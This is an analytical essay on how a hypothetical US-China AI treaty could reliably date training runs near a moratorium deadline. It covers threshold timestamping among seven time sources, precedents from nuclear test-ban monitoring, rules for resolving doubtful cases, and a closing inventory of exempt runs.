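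With two American sources, two Chinese ones, three neutral ones and $k=5$, neither country can forge or block a timestamp alone. If the AI laboratory starts its run on 9 January and both American sources help it by signing 20 December, the other five still sign 9 January. The fifth-earliest stamp is then dated 9 January, so the forgery fails. If the run really started on 20 December and both Chinese sources withhold their stamps, the other five still sign on time and the fifth stamp is dated 20 December.

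Neutral sources decide what happens if they take sides. The United States could forge a date if all three neutrals joined it, since that makes five. China would need only one neutral to block an American record, since that makes three. The three neutrals could also block everyone by acting together. Other values of $k$ shift the balance:

| $k$ | Sources needed to backdate | Sources needed to block | Neutrals a rival needs to backdate | Neutrals a rival needs to block |
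|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | None | Cannot block, even with all three |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | One | All three |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Two | Two |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | All three | One |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | Cannot backdate, even with all three | None |

No value in the table prevents a rival both from blocking a record alone and from forging one with the help of all the neutrals. This conflict is general, because if China cannot block a record alone, the American and neutral sources are enough to date it without China, and to date it falsely if they are dishonest. A treaty could prevent such forgery by requiring at least one stamp from each rival, but each rival would then have a veto.

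Five is the value that makes forgery hardest without giving either rival a veto. Preventing forgery seems the right priority, because the victim of a blocked stamp notices within minutes and can complain or call in an inspector, while a successful forgery may never be discovered.

This calculation holds only if the three neutral operators are independent of both rivals. If the United States and China each nominated a close ally for one of those places, each side would have three operators and only one would be neutral. With $k=5$, either side could then block every record. Lowering $k$ to four would prevent that, but either side could then forge records with the help of the one remaining neutral. The parties would do better to let each side veto the other's nominees. They also have to agree on a fixed list of operators, because an attacker could fill an open group with fake witnesses, as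 Syta and colleagues warn.

Faults matter as well as politics. If each of the seven sources is offline for 1% of the time and their faults are unrelated, three or more would be down together for about 18 minutes a year. With $k=6$, two failures would stop the service, and it would be down for about 18 hours a year. A flaw in software that all the sources share would make both figures far too low, so the sources should not all run the same program.

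A threshold of five can also prevent an operator from keeping two logs. Any two groups of five sources out of seven have at least

$$2k-n = 10-7 = 3$$

members in common. If only two sources are dishonest, at least one honest source would have to sign both logs. It would refuse if the treaty required sources to act as witnesses too and check that each new log head extends the last.

### How nuclear monitors share control of their stations

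The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, is a precedent for dated evidence that rivals must share. Its monitoring stations are in many of the states they cover, and they record ground tremors, sounds in the oceans and air, and radioactive material.

A seismic station must keep absolute time to within 10 milliseconds, according to *Technical Requirements to Signal Detection at Seismic Stations* (Szekely, Starovoit and colleagues, 2007). Instruments that form one array must agree to within one millisecond. In one test, engineers fed minute marks from GPS, the American satellite system, into a station's recording device and found that the device's own time labels were accurate to about 46 microseconds.

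For test ban monitoring stations, accurate clocks were easier to achieve than authenticated data. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons and security laboratory, recommended in 1996 that all critical stations sign their data (*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*). A few years later, Herrington, Rembold and colleagues still called authentication "problematic" in *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, partly because station operators lacked detailed specifications. The Sandia team rehearsed each official inspection beforehand by cutting off the GPS signal and the power, changing keys remotely, and checking that the station stored its data during a communication failure and sent it afterwards. A treaty on AI should put its time sources through the same tests.

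The member states also had to agree on whose keys to trust. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe a solution for an organisation of mutually distrusting states. They do not name it, but its sensors closely match the test-ban network. It approves a station's key in this way:

1. A team at the station generates the key pair and sends the public key to a central office in a message that the team members sign.
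2. A group of $n$ approvers checks those signatures and any other evidence that the team was really there. The office certifies the key only if at least $m$ of them agree.
3. The station then signs its data as close to the sensor as possible.
4. The organisation's data centre verifies the signatures. Member states' own data centres can track failures independently, which makes it harder for anyone at the central office to hide one.

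If somebody cuts a station's connection, the data stops arriving. An attacker cannot fill the gap with old recordings, because the data includes information that reveals a replay.

The designers first considered a mathematical scheme that divides a key among several holders, so that a minimum number must cooperate to sign. They rejected it because researchers had found ways for a small group to cheat in some versions, and because no practical version existed for the type of signature that many member states preferred. They relied instead on human approvals, which were slow. When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, only a quarter to a third of the stations were signing their data, and even users who understood the system disliked the extra work. The test-ban organisation (CTBTO) has kept up the practice, and in 2023 it ran an online course to teach nominated station staff to generate keys and install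 certificates.

A treaty could use the same approval process for AI time sources. American, Chinese and neutral observers could watch each source generate its key and jointly approve the key, so that no government could later claim it belonged to somebody else.

Another safeguard in the test-ban network is that many stations cover overlapping areas, which makes it harder to tamper with data to hide an event, according to *Putting the CTBT into practice*. If one station dated an earthquake 20 days early, the records from every other station that detected it would show the error. This safeguard would not carry over to AI activity logs, because a training run inside one building sends out no comparable signal.

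The IAEA leaves cameras and electronic seals in nuclear plants between inspections, and the seals record when somebody opens them. These devices use their own clocks to date events, and the inspected party controls the premises, so inspectors have to protect the clocks as well as the seals.

Rivals may also suspect one another of interfering with monitoring equipment. In July 2023, Chinese officials accused the United States of hacking earthquake sensors, whose data can help detect underground nuclear tests, according to The Record.

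### What AI verification proposals say about clocks

Cankaya's design for monitoring data centres specifies that the operator and the verifier each timestamp arriving hashes with their own clocks. Other governments would then have only two private records to compare. A receipt signed by both sides would give those governments a record that both had agreed on, as long as the two sides create it outside the data centre so that its timestamp cannot carry secrets out.

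Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors give written approval before a large run, and this approval comes close to such a receipt. If the inspectors also write the date and a hash of the training plan on it, both rivals will have signed a record of the earliest date on which that run could lawfully start. To date the run itself, the inspectors would need to sign again when the chips start running.

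Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: security features in chips, taps on network cables, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Their list of selected research problems includes taps, sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and small computing clusters that both sides can guard. None of the listed problems is about clocks or timestamps, although a verifier would need to date what the taps and sensors record.

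A jointly guarded cluster would be a natural place for a time source. Both sides could inspect the signing device before sealing it, and neither could open it alone. Each side could check the device's time against its own clocks every minute. The device would still need an outside connection, which the host state could cut, so it should be one source among several.

Baker and colleagues also advise caution with any verification tool that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use. The same caution applies to time sources. A missing stamp should lead to an inspection rather than an automatic halt, because a rival could trigger an automatic halt at will.

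## How should a treaty decide cases near the deadline?

Even honest time sources date a record only to within an interval, and the deadline can fall inside that interval. The parties should agree on a rule for such cases before anybody knows whom it will favour. Let $L$ be the not-before bound on the start of a run, $U$ the not-after bound, and $D$ the deadline, with both bounds widened by the stated accuracy of the stamps. Then

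$$U < D:\ \text{before}, \qquad L \ge D:\ \text{after}, \qquad L < D \le U:\ \text{undecided}.$$

If the treaty resolves doubt against the operator, a run whose start date is undecided loses its exemption, and the typical error is stopping a lawful December run. If it resolves doubt in the operator's favour, the typical error is letting a January run continue as though it had begun in December.

The better default seems to depend on how common and how harmful each error is. If a share $p$ of undecided runs really began in time, stopping a lawful run costs $c_s$, and letting a forbidden one continue costs $c_f$, then counting doubt against the operator is better when

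$$\frac{c_f}{c_s} > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If nine in ten undecided runs are honest, ruling against the operator is justified only if allowing a forbidden run does more than nine times as much harm as stopping an honest one. Negotiators could argue for years about whether it does. But the share of undecided runs that are honest depends on the default they choose. If undecided cases go in the operator's favor, a cheater can make a case undecided by unplugging a cable. If they go against the operator, a cheater gains nothing that way, and an honest operator can avoid nearly all the risk of being wrongly stopped by sending one hash well before the deadline.

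When the timing is in doubt, a treaty should decide against whoever claims the exemption. After a moratorium ends, a laboratory must therefore show that its training began after the expiry date. The weakness of this rule is that a rival could create doubt by withholding timestamps, which is why the threshold of five sources out of seven matters.

### Three cases around midnight

In the invented treaty, the deadline is 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2028. The laboratory gets a timestamp for its log head at 40 minutes past every hour and copies each timestamp into the next log entry.

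| Start entry | $L$ | $U$ | Doubt counts against the operator | Doubt counts for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First covered by the 23:40 stamp | 22:40, 31 December | 23:40, 31 December | Exempt | Exempt |
| First covered by the 00:40 stamp | 23:40, 31 December | 00:40, 1 January | Forbidden | Exempt |
| Written during a 36-hour outage | 06:00, 31 December | 18:00, 1 January | Forbidden | Exempt |
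| First stamped on 3 January, no earlier stamps | None | 3 January | Forbidden | Exempt |

If a laboratory gets hourly stamps and starts work at 23:50, ten minutes before a midnight deadline, it loses the exemption if it waits for its next routine stamp. It could avoid this by sending an extra log head for stamping at 23:51. A treaty could also require every operator to get a stamp at 23:59:50, which would leave about ten seconds in doubt, plus the margin of error.

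The interval between stamps also limits how far an operator can move a date. An entry's false date has to fit between the stamp before it and the stamp after it. With stamps $\Delta$ apart and an accuracy of $a$, the largest shift that contradicts neither stamp is

$$\Delta + 2a.$$

Hourly stamps accurate to two seconds allow a shift of at most an hour and four seconds. The laboratory's 20-day shift would need a gap of about 20 days. The longest gap sets the limit, so a year of hourly stamps with one 36-hour gap still allows a shift of 36 hours within that gap.

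Suppose the laboratory's connection fails at 06:00 on 31 December and returns at 18:00 on 1 January. Runs stamped before the failure are not in doubt. But if the laboratory dates a run to noon on 31 December, the amount of training can't show whether the run began before midnight. In the 18 hours after midnight, 50,000 H100 chips at peak speed could do $3.2\times10^{24}$ FLOP, so only a larger total would prove that the run began in December. At the laboratory's usual speed, that much training takes 44.5 hours, and the outage lasts only 36.

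The treaty can be strict about the deadline if it gives operators another way to deliver a log head. A 256-bit hash is 64 hexadecimal characters, so an operator can read it over the telephone or hand it to the inspectors on a slip of paper. If American and Chinese inspectors both sign and date the slip, it should count as a stamp.

If the time sources fail, no operator will be able to get stamps, but inspectors' signatures can take their place. The treaty should not postpone the deadline until the service returns, because a state that wanted more time could then get it by attacking the sources.

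The laboratory has a log entry dated 20 December, but the earliest outside evidence of it is a stamp from 3 January. If the treaty resolved doubt in the operator's favour, this run would be exempt, and so would the run of any operator who had never had anything stamped. But if the laboratory sent hourly log heads throughout December and the entry is missing from all of them, it wrote the entry after sending the last head at 23:40 on 31 December, so the date of 20 December is false. If the first heads of January lack the entry too, the laboratory wrote it after the deadline.

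### Which midnight, and what counts as a start

If a treaty gives its deadline only as "1 January 2028", that date begins 13 hours earlier in Beijing than in Washington. At 20:00 UTC on 31 December, it is already 04:00 on 1 January in Beijing but still 15:00 on 31 December in Washington. The treaty should give the hour in UTC, which is the legal basis for timekeeping in many countries, according to the ITU. It should also state that a run stamped exactly at midnight is late.

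Leap seconds used to complicate cases near the deadline. Timekeepers have added 27 of them since 1972, always at the end of June or December, so the last minute before a New Year deadline could have 61 seconds. Roughtime counts every day as 86,400 seconds, and Ladd and Dansarie acknowledge that it cannot represent a leap second unambiguously.

That problem will soon end, because the General Conference on Weights and Measures, which governs BIPM, voted on 15 October 2026 to stop adjusting UTC this way from 20 May 2027. According to Xinhua's *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (2026), the permitted gap between UTC and time based on the Earth's rotation will rise from 0.9 seconds to 3,600 seconds, enough to keep UTC continuous for centuries.

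The conference had decided in 2022 to raise the limit in or before 2035 (BIPM, *Resolution 4*). The committee that supervises BIPM endorsed the earlier date in March (BIPM, 2026). Euronews' *World time to drop the leap second from May 2027* (2026) attributes the vote to risks to computer systems and the prospect of the first negative leap second, which would have removed a second. The invented deadline comes seven months after the change, so its midnight will be unambiguous.

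Defining the start of a run is harder. Three events are candidates.

**Job submission** adds a line to the scheduler's queue. A laboratory could queue a thousand jobs in December, at no cost, for chips that are busy until spring.

Defining the start of training as **the first training step** is closest to ordinary usage. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a similar approach. In a passage quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. In a treaty, this definition would lead to disputes over whether a small trial was already the real run, and outsiders would not see the first step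 happen.

**A stamped commitment** to partly trained weights is the best of the three options for a treaty. It comes a little later than the true start, but outsiders can date it and check the training that produced the weights. A run's legal start would be the time on the fifth stamp for its first valid commitment. A run that crashes and resumes from committed weights would keep its original legal start.

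### Date lines in the nuclear treaty and the EU's AI Act

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also relies on an event that others can detect. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A country could build a bomb in secret and put any date on the paperwork, but it could not easily claim an explosion that no other country had detected.

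The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date, 1 January 1967, was already 18 months in the past when the treaty opened for signature, so no country could rush to qualify. The treaty gives no hour or time zone for the cutoff, but this has never mattered because no country first tested a bomb close to that date. China, the last of the five recognised nuclear powers, first tested a bomb in 1964, and India, the next country to test one, did so in 1974.

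A cutoff date in the past would likewise stop AI laboratories from rushing to start training runs before a ban. But foreign instruments had already recorded the nuclear tests, whereas few laboratories today have timestamps from outside sources for their training. For unreleased models and unfinished runs, the verifier would have little evidence except the operators' own logs.

The EU's AI Act uses the date a company places a model on the market. Providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this rule, which appears in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

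A company's customers know when its model went on sale, so that date is hard to falsify. The exemption is also temporary, so a false date gains the company at most two years. An AI treaty could copy this time limit by requiring exempt runs to finish by a fixed date, after which no claim about December would help.

The July amendment changed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring and education. If a company lawfully markets one unit before the relevant deadline, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. The exemption generally lasts until the design changes significantly. That limit would suit a treaty well, but letting early work exempt later work would be dangerous if applied to training, because a token amount of work in December could exempt an enormous run.

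EU legislators also chose fixed dates over a flexible start. The Commission had wanted the rules for high-risk AI to begin after it confirmed that technical standards were ready, or by fixed dates at the latest. The Council and the Parliament rejected this, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues ties its exemption for existing AIs to the day the agreement enters into force. A separate fixed date, like the one in the nuclear treaty, would let operators and inspectors plan for the deadline.

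### A closing inventory

That planning should include a closing inventory, a complete list of exempt runs that the parties finish before the deadline. For the invented treaty it could work like this:

1. By 24 December, each operator declares every run for which it wants an exemption, with the planned FLOP, the chips and a hash of the training plan.
2. The operator hashes each run's current weights and optimiser state together with a fresh beacon value. It sends the hash to the verifier and all seven time sources, and needs five stamps.
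3. It repeats this on 31 December, and can add runs begun in the meantime.
4. At midnight the verifier closes the list and publishes a Merkle root that covers it, so that nobody can add a run later.

If a laboratory claims on 9 January that an unlisted run began on 20 December, the claim fails by default, and nobody has to examine the laboratory's scheduler or clocks. The early round also limits the damage from an outage, because a cable that breaks on New Year's Eve can affect only runs that were not on the first list.

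A laboratory could abuse the list by padding it with stamped plans for runs it has not begun. Requiring one real training step for each plan would do little to prevent this, because a step is a tiny part of a run.

The treaty could instead require each listed run to have completed 5% of its planned training. The run of $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP would reach 5% after 13.9 hours on all 50,000 chips, so the laboratory could bring at most 53 such runs to that point in December. If exempt runs must also finish by 31 March, the laboratory has time to complete only eight of them at its usual speed.

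Because there are so few entries, the verifier can test each one by re-running a few training steps. This test would catch an entry for a run that never began, since there would be no training to reproduce.

This doesn't eliminate padding. A laboratory with one real run could spend about four days of December bringing seven others to 5%, and then hold eight exemptions. If the requirement were 25%, this would take about 20 days, but the rule would also exclude any genuine run of this size that began after the early hours of 29 December. Under the 5% rule, the latest start is mid-morning on 31 December. Negotiators should therefore publish the percentage together with the deadline.

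A laboratory might also disguise a different training run as a listed one. The treaty should therefore require that any weights the run produces after the deadline be trained from the committed weights, following the declared plan and staying within the declared FLOP. A significant design change should end the exemption, as it does for high-risk AI systems in the EU.
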